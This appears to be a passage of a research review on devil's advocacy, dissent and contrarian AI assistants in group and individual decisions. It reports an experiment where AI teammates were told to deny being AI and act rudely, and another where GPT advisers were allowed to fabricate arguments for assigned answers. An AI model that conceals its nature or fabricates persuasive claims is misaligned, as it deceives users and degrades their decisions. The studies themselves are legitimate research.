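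### Whether it matters that the dissenter means it

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether the same arguments have the same effect when they come from a devil's advocate as when they come from a sincere dissenter. In an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), participants considered a case about compensation and saw arguments that they believed came from three other people, but that the researchers had written. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. In some versions the third, person B, argued for a high sum. Some participants were told that this was B's real opinion, and others that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted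 the thoughts and coded each as the participant's own or a paraphrase of what they had read.

The label made a difference. The devil's advocate seemed mostly to make people think of more support for their original position instead of considering the case from other angles, possibly because they didn't know what the advocate really believed. A follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose own view was unknown. This time the measure was the number and quality of the solutions people came up with, and the sincere dissenter did better than all three devil's advocates.

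Even when listeners knew that the devil's advocate believed the assigned position, the advocate's argument worked less well than ordinary dissent. So the assignment itself seems to weaken an argument. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that you can't argue with someone who is only pretending. If that's right, the trouble may be that answering a devil's advocate makes no difference, because the advocate has to find another objection even when a sincere critic might concede the point.

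A second research group compared real and assigned dissent among employees and managers rather than students. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 participants into groups of three. In some groups all the members preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. The researchers measured whether the groups mainly looked for information that supported the option they already favoured. Real differences of opinion reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, probably because people become less sure of themselves when a colleague disagrees, and so more willing to look at evidence against their view.

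Neither research group measured whether people made correct decisions. A person can have many thoughts about a case and still get it wrong, and a balanced search for information may turn up nothing that changes the choice. These experiments are good evidence that people think and search differently when they believe the dissent is real, but only indirect evidence that they decide better. They don't contradict Schwenk's meta-analysis, since a devil's advocate can be worse than a sincere dissenter but still better than no dissenter.

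### When disagreement becomes personal

In the meta-analyses, task conflict looked worst in studies where it occurred alongside personal friction. De Wit, Jehn and Scheepers (2013), in *Task conflict, information processing, and decision-making*, tested whether the friction causes the harm. They used a hidden profile about a road accident with four suspects. Each participant received clues that pointed to Mr X, and nearly all named him. Two supposed teammates then disagreed, one blaming Mrs Y and the other Mr Z, and each explained the clues behind their choice. Together, the clues proved that the guilty person was Mr X's son, whom nobody had suggested.

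Because the teammates followed a script, every participant received all the facts. Groups usually fail at a hidden profile because people don't share what they know. With that cause removed, the experiment tested only whether participants would use what they had heard.

In the first experiment, with 81 people, the researchers measured how much friction each participant felt after hearing the disagreement. The teammates had spoken in a neutral voice and kept a straight face, but some participants still took the disagreement personally. For every extra point on the friction scale, the odds of sticking with Mr X instead of finding the right answer were about 3.6 times higher. This doesn't establish that friction made people stick with Mr X, because people who are quick to take offence may also be stubborn for other reasons.

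In the second experiment, the researchers created the friction themselves and kept it unrelated to the accident. Participants first rated some paintings and exchanged messages with their teammates about their favourite artist. Half of them, chosen at random, had teammates who shared their taste. The other half received insulting replies, including one saying, in effect, that any poser would claim to like that artist. Everyone then turned to the accident and faced the same disagreement as before.

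The analysis covers 47 people in each condition. The regression coefficients that de Wit gives in his thesis imply the following results:

| Final answer | Friendly exchange about art | Insulting exchange about art |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the wrong first answer | 14 | 26 |
| Found the right answer | 23 | 13 |
| Adopted a teammate's wrong answer | 10 | 8 |

The insults cut the share of people who found the right answer from about half to just over a quarter. Insulted participants also used less of what their teammates told them. Of the unshared clues they cited when explaining their final answer, 28% came from teammates, compared with 46% in the friendly condition. They reported less motivation to consider all the information but felt no less able to deal with the disagreement, so they seem to have been unwilling to listen rather than too upset to think.

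This is stronger evidence than the surveys provide, because the arguments about the accident were the same in both conditions and participants were randomly assigned to be insulted or not. But the experiment was small and used students. Since everyone met disagreement, it shows that insults make people respond worse to disagreement, not that friendly disagreement is better than none. Like the students choosing a pilot, the participants also started out wrong, so refusing to change their answer was always a mistake. If their first answer had been right, refusing could have kept them from switching to a wrong one.

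### Predictions for an assistant instructed to oppose

An assistant that pushes back unconditionally is a devil's advocate, and the experiments suggest that it should be useful for examining a plan that nobody has criticised yet. If it tells a woman not to invest in her friend's restaurant, she may go back to the draft agreement and read the clause that makes her liable for the restaurant's debts. But if neither she nor the assistant knows that her friend has already closed two restaurants, the assistant's opposition will not reveal it.

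A user should benefit less from an assistant's objections to her plan if she knows that it would have opposed whatever she said. Nemeth's results imply that she would then use the objections as practice in defending the plan. But an assistant's instructions are usually hidden from the user, so she might mistake the objections for a real assessment. These predictions assume that people care whether a machine's dissent is authentic, which experiments with human dissenters can't establish.

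An insulting assistant would probably help users less than a polite one that raises the same objections. Most of the harm would probably fall on users who are wrong, because they have the most to gain from listening. The 1986 satisfaction ratings suggest that even polite opposition may be less popular than agreement. However, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* that counterarguments from an AI improved satisfaction in groups of four.

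The experiments give the least guidance about users who are already right. Changing their minds could hardly have made the hidden-profile groups' decisions worse, so those groups' success rates can't be used to estimate how an assistant that opposes everything would affect its users' decisions.

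## AI devil's advocates and contrarian teammates

Since 2024, researchers have been adding language models to human groups to see what happens when an AI disagrees. An AI can play devil's advocate without the awkwardness a person may feel in the role, and researchers can control what it opposes and its tone. In most of these experiments, participants still had human teammates, so the experiments fall between the research on human groups and the case of one user talking to an assistant.

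### Opposing an algorithm or opposing the group

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues asked groups of three to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The members read a short profile of each defendant, including age, race and earlier crimes, and each recorded a prediction. They then saw the prediction of an AI model called RiskComp, discussed the case in a text chat and made their final predictions. The majority's answer counted as the group's. Each group judged eight defendants and earned a small bonus for every correct decision.

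RiskComp was a simple statistical model. The researchers deliberately left Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier crimes out of its training data so that it would do badly on such defendants. Among the cases in the experiment, it was correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others. Each group judged two of these defendants and six others, so RiskComp was correct about 56% of the time on average, and groups needed to work out when to ignore it.

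Of the 120 groups (350 members in all), 24 had no devil's advocate. The other 96 had one that ran on GPT-3.5, and their members knew what it was. In some groups it opposed RiskComp's prediction, and in others it opposed the prediction most members had made at the start. Some advocates were static and posted only three short criticisms at the beginning. Others were interactive and kept responding during the discussion, but only to members whose reasoning supported the prediction the advocate opposed.

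Only the interactive advocate that opposed RiskComp improved accuracy. Its groups scored 0.135 standard deviations higher than groups with no advocate (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269, p = .047). The gain was at most about 7 percentage points, or roughly half a question out of eight. The evidence is weak because the researchers compared four kinds of advocate with the control. If none of them had any effect, there would still be about a 15% chance that at least one would appear to work by this standard.

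RiskComp was right more often than not, so an advocate that always opposed it was usually arguing for the wrong answer. If the gain is real, members must have accepted some of the advocate's objections and rejected others.

How often groups followed RiskComp doesn't explain the gain in accuracy. None of the advocates reliably changed how often groups followed it when it was wrong, which was the mistake they were meant to prevent. When RiskComp was right, groups with a static advocate arguing against it followed it slightly more often than the control groups did, an odd result that may well be chance. The gain came mainly from the kinds of defendants that RiskComp had been trained on, not from those it handled worst. In one group, a static advocate asked whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants. This was a good question, but it was a guess, because the researchers had told the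 advocate nothing about RiskComp's training.

The advocate that opposed the majority most resembles an assistant that always pushes back, because it challenged what people themselves believed. Neither its static nor its interactive version detectably improved accuracy. However, only 17 groups completed the experiment with the interactive version, compared with 28 for the interactive advocate that opposed RiskComp. Chiang and colleagues didn't record why people dropped out, so they can't rule out that some advocates led people to quit.

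People's impressions were a poor guide to accuracy. Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest, at 4.11 out of 5. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful (3.82 compared with 4.41) and less precise (3.94 compared with 4.39) than members of the control groups did. They didn't report more mental effort, time pressure or frustration. People rated the interactive advocates above the static ones whichever prediction the advocates opposed, although accuracy was higher with only one of the two interactive versions.

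It's also unclear whether the improvement came from disagreement. Groups with the interactive advocate that opposed RiskComp wrote about 200 more words than the control groups, and simply asking people to keep talking might have worked as well. People generally answered the advocates' questions, but an advocate sometimes annoyed them by repeating itself or asking about facts that weren't in the profile. GPT-3.5 was far weaker than 2026 models, which would probably make better objections, so this is best treated as an early result that needs repeating.

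Later experiments with groups mostly gave the AI a broader role. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) tested GPT-4o as a facilitator in a hidden-profile task with 1,475 people in 281 groups. The facilitator got people to share more information, but the groups didn't make significantly better choices, and neither did groups with a human facilitator. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three chose a job candidate, some without AI and the rest with a language model that summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and played devil's advocate. When the model wrote to the whole group, members disclosed more about the best candidate. But the model provided all three kinds of help together, so the result can't be credited to the devil's advocacy. Alsobay's experiment also shows that more disclosure doesn't always lead to a better decision.

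### Teammates that people didn't know were AI

*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 905 people worked in 572 groups of three. Each person did a task alone, discussed it in a text chat for ten minutes and then did it alone again. Some people ranked twelve items by usefulness after a plane crash in freezing woods, others decided whether a self-driving car should kill its passenger or ten pedestrians, and others invented the plot of a film. Only the survival task had an answer key, a ranking by experts.

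Some groups were all human, and the others included one or two AI teammates. The researchers didn't tell participants that AI might be present, and they instructed the AIs to deny being AI if anyone asked. Afterwards, participants correctly identified 31% of the AI teammates but also mistook 28% of the human ones for AI, so they did little better than guessing. Most people who met a contrarian AI therefore probably thought it was a person who really disagreed, unlike Chiang's participants, who knew their advocate was playing a role.

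The contrarian AIs were instructed to challenge or dismiss suggestions, interrupt any consensus, be blunt, and occasionally sound annoyed or indifferent, with remarks like "whatever". The supportive AIs praised ideas, thanked people, asked for their opinions and disagreed only gently. Because the two differed in both stance and tone, the experiment can't separate the effect of being opposed from the effect of being treated rudely.

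A main outcome was psychological safety, how far people feel they can take risks in a team, such as admitting a mistake or raising a problem, without others holding it against them. One contrarian AI lowered it by 0.67 standard deviations compared with all-human groups, and two lowered it by 0.88. The first drop means that about three quarters of the people in all-human groups felt safer than the average person with one contrarian AI teammate. Two raters who didn't know which groups included an AI also scored the quality of each discussion. One contrarian AI lowered this score by 0.86, and one supportive AI raised it by 0.59.

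These figures come from the film-plot task, although the paper presents them as its general result. With one contrarian AI, psychological safety fell by only about 0.31 on the survival task and 0.07 on the car dilemma, and discussion quality fell by 0.04 and 0.12 respectively. The differences between tasks are uncertain too, but the harm seems to have been greatest in creative work. Perhaps people take criticism of something they invented more personally.

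The raters gave low marks for discussion quality when people ignored or dismissed each other's ideas, and the researchers had told the contrarian AIs to dismiss ideas. If the raters counted the AIs' own messages, a contrarian AI could lower the score without changing how the humans behaved.

### Why the survival result doesn't show that disagreement helped

The result that seems to favour disagreement came from the survival task, where people with one contrarian AI in their group improved their rankings much more than people in all-human groups. The table shows the differences from all-human groups on this task, in standard deviations, calculated from the averages that Yan and colleagues report.

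| AI teammates | Psychological safety | Discussion quality | Improvement in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contrarian | −0.31 | −0.04 | 0.85 |
| Two contrarian | −0.60 | −0.33 | 0.43 |
| One supportive | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Two supportive | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| One of each | −0.44 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

An improvement of 0.85 is large. It means the average person with one contrarian teammate improved more than about 80% of people in all-human groups. Yan and colleagues suggest that a contrarian style helps with analytical problems but has a social downside.

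However, people with two supportive AIs also improved more than people in all-human groups, by 0.62, and this difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The gap between 0.85 and 0.62 could easily be due to chance (p = .30). Something other than disagreement must have helped the people whose AI teammates mostly agreed with them, and it may have helped the groups with a contrarian AI as well.

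The most likely explanation is the AIs' knowledge. A language model's training data includes a lot of text about surviving in the cold, and it may include the answers, since the exercise and its expert ranking appear in a 1987 textbook. The experts ranked a cigarette lighter without fluid first, because its spark can start a fire, and the map last. People often get such items wrong, and an AI could correct them whether it was friendly or rude. The experiment didn't include a group whose AI offered its ranking without taking sides, which would have tested this explanation.

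The best evidence that disagreement helps comes from comparing groups with the same number of AIs. On the survival task, people with one contrarian AI improved by 0.46 more than people with one supportive AI. This difference would be significant if it were the only comparison, but it is not significant after correcting for the fifteen comparisons the researchers made (p = .13). With two AIs, people with supportive teammates improved slightly more, though that difference could also be chance. On the other two tasks, a single contrarian AI made practically no difference to improvement. Disagreement may have helped on the survival task, but the experiment doesn't provide firm evidence that it did.

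The table also shows that a discussion can be rated highly without helping people much. Raters gave the highest scores to discussions in groups with one supportive AI, but members of those groups improved less than members of groups with one contrarian AI. Raters scored the contrarian groups' discussions about the same as those of all-human groups.

### An AI that criticises designs

In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students, each working alone, to improve a website where residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti to their city. After a first draft, a third of the students simply reviewed their own work. Another third used written prompts to think about who might object to their proposals. The rest received objections from an AI agent, written from the point of view of people such as city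 staff or elderly residents. The researchers deliberately made the agent's tone adversarial.

The written prompts were adapted from the agent's instructions, so this experiment comes closer than the others to separating the effect of opposition from the effect of the ideas behind it. Students who received the agent's objections edited an average of 1.9 ideas, compared with 1.6 for those with written prompts and 0.5 for those who only reviewed their work. The difference between the agent and the prompts could easily be chance. Both groups also reported reconsidering what makes a design effective more than the review-only students did, and the two groups' average ratings were identical. If these changes were a benefit, most of it seems to have come from thinking about who might object, which students can do without an AI opponent.

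The agent did have some advantages. Its objections were specific to each proposal, and students sometimes made changes in response. One student had proposed a chatbot that would answer every question online, but changed it to pass people on to the city's call centre after the agent pointed out that elderly residents might not use computers. Only the students with the agent said the exercise changed their thinking significantly more than reviewing alone did.

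But nobody independently judged whether the designs improved. More editing could mean improvement, or that students gave in to objections that didn't matter. The students marked about half of the agent's objections as useful and a quarter as not useful. Several felt more confident because the agent had "tested" their ideas, but Han and Martelaro warn that imagined objections can't replace asking the people who will use the website.

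### An AI that speaks up for the minority

Lee and colleagues put 96 people into 24 groups, each with three seniors and one junior. They told the juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation, so disagreeing could cost them money. Different briefings led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bolder one in decisions such as whom to promote. Every group made one decision without AI and one with it.

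In half of the groups, the AI posted a gently worded counterargument after every eight messages. Juniors in these groups rated their satisfaction with the decision about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than they did without the AI, and they felt just as psychologically safe. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The researchers expected this to protect juniors, but their psychological safety fell by 1.4 points. Some had hoped that the AI would give their opinion more weight, then watched the seniors dismiss it. One senior said they "just kind of ignored" the AI because it was an AI.

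These estimates are rough because each half had only 12 juniors. They also measure how people felt about the decisions rather than how good the decisions were, since the options had no correct answer and participants rated their own decisions. The groups' final choices matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, so the counterarguments may have made juniors happier with decisions that mostly still went against them.

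### Did the disagreement become personal?

Research on human teams suggests that disagreement about the work often comes with personal friction, and that the friction causes much of the harm. None of these four experiments measured friction directly. The nearest measures are psychological safety and people's ratings of their teammates, and they suggest that how an AI disagrees matters at least as much as whether it does. Psychological safety fell in groups with Yan's rude contrarian AI, but not in groups where Lee's AI argued gently against the majority. However, the participants and tasks also differed, and Lee's participants knew that the counterarguments came from an AI, while Yan's mostly thought that a person was being rude to them.

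Criticism may hurt less when people know it comes from an AI. The design students knew that their harsh critic was an AI, and on average they rated the experience as enjoyable, at 5.1 out of 7. One student reported skipping over the aggressive tone and concentrating on the information. But another still felt that the AI had made the whole design look like "bullshit".

In Chiang's experiment, participants gave the low ratings to their human teammates. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made the groups uncomfortable. Alternatively, the advocate may have drawn attention to weak reasoning and helped people judge their teammates' contributions more accurately. The ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

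It's harder to say whether friction made people less accurate. When de Wit and his colleagues had teammates insult people before a disagreement, the share who found the right answer fell by almost half. The effect was less clear with AI. Chiang's most accurate groups had the lowest opinion of their teammates' information, and in Yan's survival task the people who improved most had a rude teammate. But a rude teammate that knows the answer can still help, and might have helped more if it had been polite.

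One pattern in the survival task fits the idea that friction is harmful. Adding a second contrarian AI lowered psychological safety from 0.31 to 0.60 below the level of all-human groups, and groups with two contrarian AIs improved about half as much as groups with one. But that difference in improvement narrowly missed significance even before correction (p = .057), and the groups with two AIs also had one fewer human. To test whether rudeness was responsible, researchers would need to compare groups that receive the same objections from the same number of AIs, phrased politely for some groups and rudely for others.

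## Forecasters who talked to an agreeing or a disagreeing chatbot

The effect of a chatbot's stance is easier to isolate when one person talks to it alone, because no teammates can supply missing facts or take offence. The preprint *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people’s inaccurate predictions* reports two such experiments on forecasting (an LLM is a large language model). The researchers reasoned that arguing with someone who disagrees can expose weak assumptions, but that people avoid such arguments because they are unpleasant or hard to arrange. Arguing with a chatbot might expose those assumptions without being unpleasant.

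The 807 adults made 4,564 predictions, or five to six each. For every event, participants estimated how likely it was, discussed their reasoning with the chatbot, and then made a second prediction. The researchers set the chatbot either to support the participant's reasoning or to criticise it, so the critical chatbot pushed back regardless of how good the reasoning was. In the second experiment, they also offered incentives and preregistered the study, recording their plans before collecting the data.

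People whose first prediction was wrong made more accurate final predictions after talking to the critical chatbot than after talking to the supportive one, mainly because they moved towards the actual outcome more often. But when the first prediction was accurate, talking to a chatbot made people's predictions less accurate. The researchers conclude that chatbots should challenge users' views, and that the challenge should depend on how accurate a user's prediction is likely to be.

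The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size or the average over all 4,564 predictions. A user would most want to know the average, since she can't tell in advance which of her predictions will be wrong.

### How empty arguments can produce the same pattern

Suppose 100 people each give a different new restaurant a 70% chance of still being open in two years, and that 70% is exactly right, so 70 of the restaurants stay open. A critical chatbot raises an objection with no substance, and everyone who hears it drops to 60%. A supportive chatbot offers equally empty encouragement, and everyone who hears it goes up to 80%. The table shows the average Brier scores, where lower is better. All the numbers are invented.

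| | No chatbot (70%) | Critical chatbot (60%) | Supportive chatbot (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 restaurants that close | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| The 70 that stay open | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| All 100 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Over all 100 restaurants, forecasters did equally well with either chatbot, and slightly worse than with no chatbot. Disagreement appears to work very well on the restaurants that closed alone, but more than half of its advantage there comes from the supportive chatbot making bad scores worse.

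Anything that pushes people off their first view moves them towards the truth if that view was wrong and away from it if it was right. The preprint's results for wrong and right predictions would therefore look much the same whether or not the critical chatbot made excellent points.

The finding that people who started out wrong moved towards the outcome more often with the critical chatbot isn't strong evidence either. If someone gives a 70% chance to an event that then doesn't happen, any reduction in that forecast is a move towards the outcome. The finding therefore shows that people gave way to the critical chatbot more than to the supportive one, which is unsurprising.

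Random changes of mind may be part of the reason why accurate predictions got worse after a conversation with a chatbot. If an event happens, a forecast of 95% could have risen by only 5 points but fallen by 95, so a random change would tend to make it worse, while a random change to a forecast of 5% would tend to improve it. A group that predicted twice without talking to a chatbot would show how much of the change happens anyway.

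### Why a forecast is wrong only in hindsight

In the example, the 30 people whose restaurants closed had still made the right forecast of 70%. Sorting forecasts by outcome groups people like them with people who misjudged the odds.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show how badly this kind of sorting can mislead. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, most of them between −2 and 2, and compared two forecasters. One made the best possible use of the available information. The other, whom they call the extremist, added 2.5 to each of the first one's forecasts. Over all the outcomes, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 compared with 1.35. In the same way, if people judge economists only after a financial crisis, an economist who predicts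 a crisis every year will look best.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by the value the forecaster gave and averaging the outcomes in each group, because sorting by the forecast doesn't cause this problem. For the chatbot experiments, this would mean taking everyone who started at about 70%, regardless of the outcome, and checking whether those who talked to a disagreeing chatbot ended up with better scores than those who talked to an agreeing one.

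The problem matters less the more predictable the events were. When Lerch and colleagues made outcomes highly predictable in their simulations, the good forecaster won even on the extreme ones. If someone gives a 20% chance to an event that any informed person would call nearly certain, the forecast is a mistake, and a chatbot that talks them out of it has helped them. The more the events in the preprint were like this, the more its results reflect bad judgement rather than bad luck.

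### Disagreement with an imaginary friend

People can get a similar pattern of gains and losses without hearing any arguments. Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2025), in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, ran three experiments with a total of 2,884 people. Participants estimated percentages, such as the share of the world's tea that China produces. Later, the researchers asked some of them for a second guess and asked the others to answer as a friend with very different views would. They then averaged each person's two answers and measured how much more accurate the average was than the first answer. Averaging is a reasonable stand-in for partly giving in to an objection.

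Imagining a friend gave people no new information about tea, but it changed their answers a lot. The correlation between first and second answers was .33, compared with at least .74 among people who just guessed again. Accuracy improved much less reliably. Only one of the three experiments found an overall advantage for imagining the friend, and that estimate was very uncertain.

Results differed widely between hard and easy questions, which the overall result doesn't show. The first two experiments used 120 questions, which the researchers ranked by how far people's first answers were from the truth. On the 30 hardest, imagining the friend worked better than guessing again for 20 questions in one experiment and 22 in the other. On the 30 easiest, it worked better for only 11 and 9. The third experiment used rankings from the first two, so the researchers had decided which questions were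 hard before its participants answered. Imagining the friend worked better on 13 of the 15 hard questions and 5 of the 15 easy ones.

The third experiment is the most convincing because the ranking came from other people's errors. It shows that a push away from the first answer can help on questions that most people get badly wrong, even if the push contains no information.

This line of research began with *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates* (2022), in which Van de Calseyde and Efendić reported that asking people to take a disagreeing view improved their estimates across five experiments with 6,425 participants. When the psychologist Fiechter reanalysed the data and allowed the effect to differ from question to question, the overall improvement disappeared. *From inner diversity to outer crowds*, a reanalysis of several data sets on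 second guesses, similarly found that taking a disagreeing view reduced a whole group's error on some questions and increased it on others, with no improvement on average.

The preprint's claim could shrink in the same way. Its title already limits the claim to inaccurate predictions, but a reader deciding whether to use a disagreeing chatbot still needs to know the average effect across all predictions.

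### What real information would look like

More accurate predictions on average would be the most direct evidence that disagreement helps. Researchers could also look at how much people change their predictions. Among people who start at 70%, an empty objection should have the same effect whether or not the event later happens, because nobody in the conversation knows the outcome. If people lower their predictions more for events that don't happen, something relevant to the outcome must have come up in the conversation.

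Suppose that in the restaurant example people lower their forecast to 55% when the restaurant is going to close, but only to 65% when it is going to stay open. The average Brier score then improves from 0.21 to about 0.18. This would be a real benefit whether the information came from the chatbot or the chatbot's questions reminded people of something they already knew, such as how quiet the street is in winter.

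Researchers should measure these changes in forecasts in percentage points, because Brier scores can make the same change look larger for people who were wrong than for people who were right. When a forecast drops from 70% to 60%, its Brier score improves by 0.13 if the event doesn't happen but worsens by only 0.07 if it does.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), an older experiment, didn't test disagreement, but it did report an average over all forecasts. In November 2023, its 991 participants forecast six quantities, such as the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. Some used GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like an expert forecaster. Others used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A control group used an older, weaker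 model that gave no forecasts.

People's errors were 24% smaller with the expert assistant than in the control group, and 28% smaller with the biased one. The biased assistant did slightly better only because of one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Without that question, errors were 41% smaller with the expert assistant and 29% smaller with the biased one. Both assistants probably helped by giving people a rough idea of unfamiliar quantities. When the researchers asked the biased assistant how many commercial flights would be in operation on the last day of the year, its estimate was 46% too high, but its users' forecasts were still much closer to the truth than the control group's.

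This gain is an average, so sorting forecasts by outcome can't have produced it. But participants could consult the assistant before recording their only forecast for each quantity, so the experiment can't show how many people the assistants corrected and how many they misled. It also lacked a no-AI control, and results from a 2023 model are a poor guide to how much assistants in 2026 would help.

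### The break-even rule

When a question has a right answer, the average effect on accuracy depends on how often people correct wrong answers and how often they give up right ones. *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025) includes conversations between students and a language model in which each happened. In one, a student who was wrong and unsure challenged the model. It conceded the point but kept its answer, which was correct, and the student adopted it. In another, the model was wrong but had the highest confidence the researchers' scale allowed. The student switched from the right answer to the wrong one and became more confident. The researchers chose these conversations as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common either result is.

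A short formula shows how the two kinds of change add up. Let p be the share of people whose initial judgement is right. Let g be the share of the people who were wrong that pushback leads to the right answer, not counting those who would have corrected themselves anyway. Let h be the share of the people who were right that it leads to a wrong answer, again not counting those who would have switched anyway. The change in the share of people who end up right is then:

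net gain = (1 − p)g − ph

The first part is the corrective revisions and the second is the harmful reversals. They cancel out when g = p(g + h), which gives the break-even point:

p = g / (g + h)

Pushback raises accuracy if the share of people who start out right is below this point, and lowers it if the share is above.

As a hypothetical example, suppose pushback corrects 30% of the people who were wrong and misleads 15% of those who were right. Accuracy then rises only if fewer than about 67% of people (.30/.45) start out right. If 60% do, accuracy rises by 3 percentage points. If 80% do, it falls by 6 points. Pushback can therefore lower accuracy even when it is twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, because many more people may start out right than wrong.

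If an objection moves everyone equally, g and h are equal and the break-even point is .50. Such an objection helps only when most people are wrong, so it did harm in the earlier example, where 60 of 100 started out right.

The formula weights all mistakes equally, which is often unrealistic. If a harmful reversal does k times as much harm as a corrective revision does good, the break-even point becomes g/(g + kh). With the same invented rates and k = 2, it falls from .67 to .50. A woman deciding whether to put her savings into a friend's restaurant might mind being talked into a bad investment much more than being talked out of a good one. An assistant that argues for investing would need to be right more often than one that argues against it.

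Informed pushback changes the result because the assistant doesn't challenge everyone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it disagrees with 70% of the people who are wrong and 20% of those who are right, and that the people it challenges respond at the same rates as before. It then corrects .70 × .30 = 21% of those who were wrong and misleads .20 × .15 = 3% of those who were right. The break-even point rises to .21/.24, or about .88.

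| Share who start out right | Pushback for everyone | Informed pushback |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +3 points | +7 points |
| 80% | −6 points | +2 points |
| 90% | −11 points | −1 point |

When 80% of people are right to begin with, choosing whom to challenge turns a loss into a gain of about 2 points. When 90% are right, even the selective assistant does slight harm, because it misleads more people than it corrects. Its advantage would also change if users learned that it objects only when it has a reason, because they might then give way more often, which would increase both corrections and harmful reversals.

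### Choosing whom to challenge in advance

Researchers can sort predictions into right and wrong once the outcomes are known, but an assistant has to decide whether to object before then. It therefore needs some other sign of who is probably wrong, and the most obvious one is its own assessment. But if that assessment is no more accurate than the user's, a disagreement between them is weak evidence that the user is wrong.

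Van de Calseyde and Efendić suggest using a person's confidence or response time to gauge accuracy, since both tend to correlate with it. An assistant could ask users how sure they are and object more readily when they are unsure. But it would then be least likely to challenge people who are confident and wrong, who may need it more than others.

Another possible sign is how much people's answers differ. When the researchers defined "hard" questions by the spread of first answers instead of the average error, the imaginary friend still helped more on the hard ones. Measuring the spread doesn't require knowing the truth, so it could work for forecasts, but only if many people have answered the same question. A developer might have many answers about who will win an election but not about whether a particular restaurant will survive.

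An assistant could also avoid having to guess who is wrong by offering evidence chosen without regard to the user's view.

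## Assistants assigned a side: persuaders, partisans and debaters

Researchers can tell an AI which side to argue for, so that it defends the correct answer against some people and a wrong answer against others. They can then count how many wrong answers the AI's disagreement corrects and how many right ones it overturns.

### One adviser with an answer to defend

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real one. In the first three experiments, students got about half right, as they would have by guessing. Each person then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was OpenAI's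 GPT-4.5, except in the fourth experiment, where it was either GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for and explicitly allowed the models to make things up.

In the first four conversations, the adviser agreed with the person twice and disagreed twice. Depending on the group, it was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the person's answer. Only some people learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation of the first three experiments.

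| Fifth question | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person unsure, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Person unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Person confident and right, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Person confident and right, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

People who had just watched the adviser get four answers wrong still followed it 61% of the time if they were unsure. Some would have switched anyway, and Jones and colleagues put the chance rate for unsure people at about 40%. On average, this group rated the adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so many of them followed an adviser they rated poorly. When people got no feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. Ordinary use is closer to this no-feedback condition, since someone who asks an assistant about a partnership agreement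 seldom finds out right away whether the answer was correct.

This persuasion did not make people more accurate in the first experiment. On the fifth question, 51% were right before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

### People who are right give way almost as often

The case for unconditional pushback depends on people who are right being harder to talk out of their answers than people who are wrong. Jones and colleagues found that they are, but not by much. Across the conversations in which the adviser's record gave no clue to whether it was right this time, the language models won over 81% of the people who were wrong and 71% of those who were right. At those rates, the break-even rule implies that opposing everyone raises accuracy only when fewer than about 53% of people start out right.

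People who were right were harder to talk out of their answers when they were confident. The researchers' statistical model predicts that an AI adviser will talk 82% of people out of a right answer if they are 50% sure of it, and 60%, still a majority, if they are 90% sure. Confidence made less difference to people who were wrong, with predicted rates of 83% and 77%. It was also a poor sign of who was right, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

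Giving reasons did help people tell true advice from false. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. When the message contradicted them and they got no feedback, 25% accepted it if it was true and 32% if it was false, so contradiction alone didn't help them tell the difference. Among people who could discuss the question, the figures were 81% and 48%.

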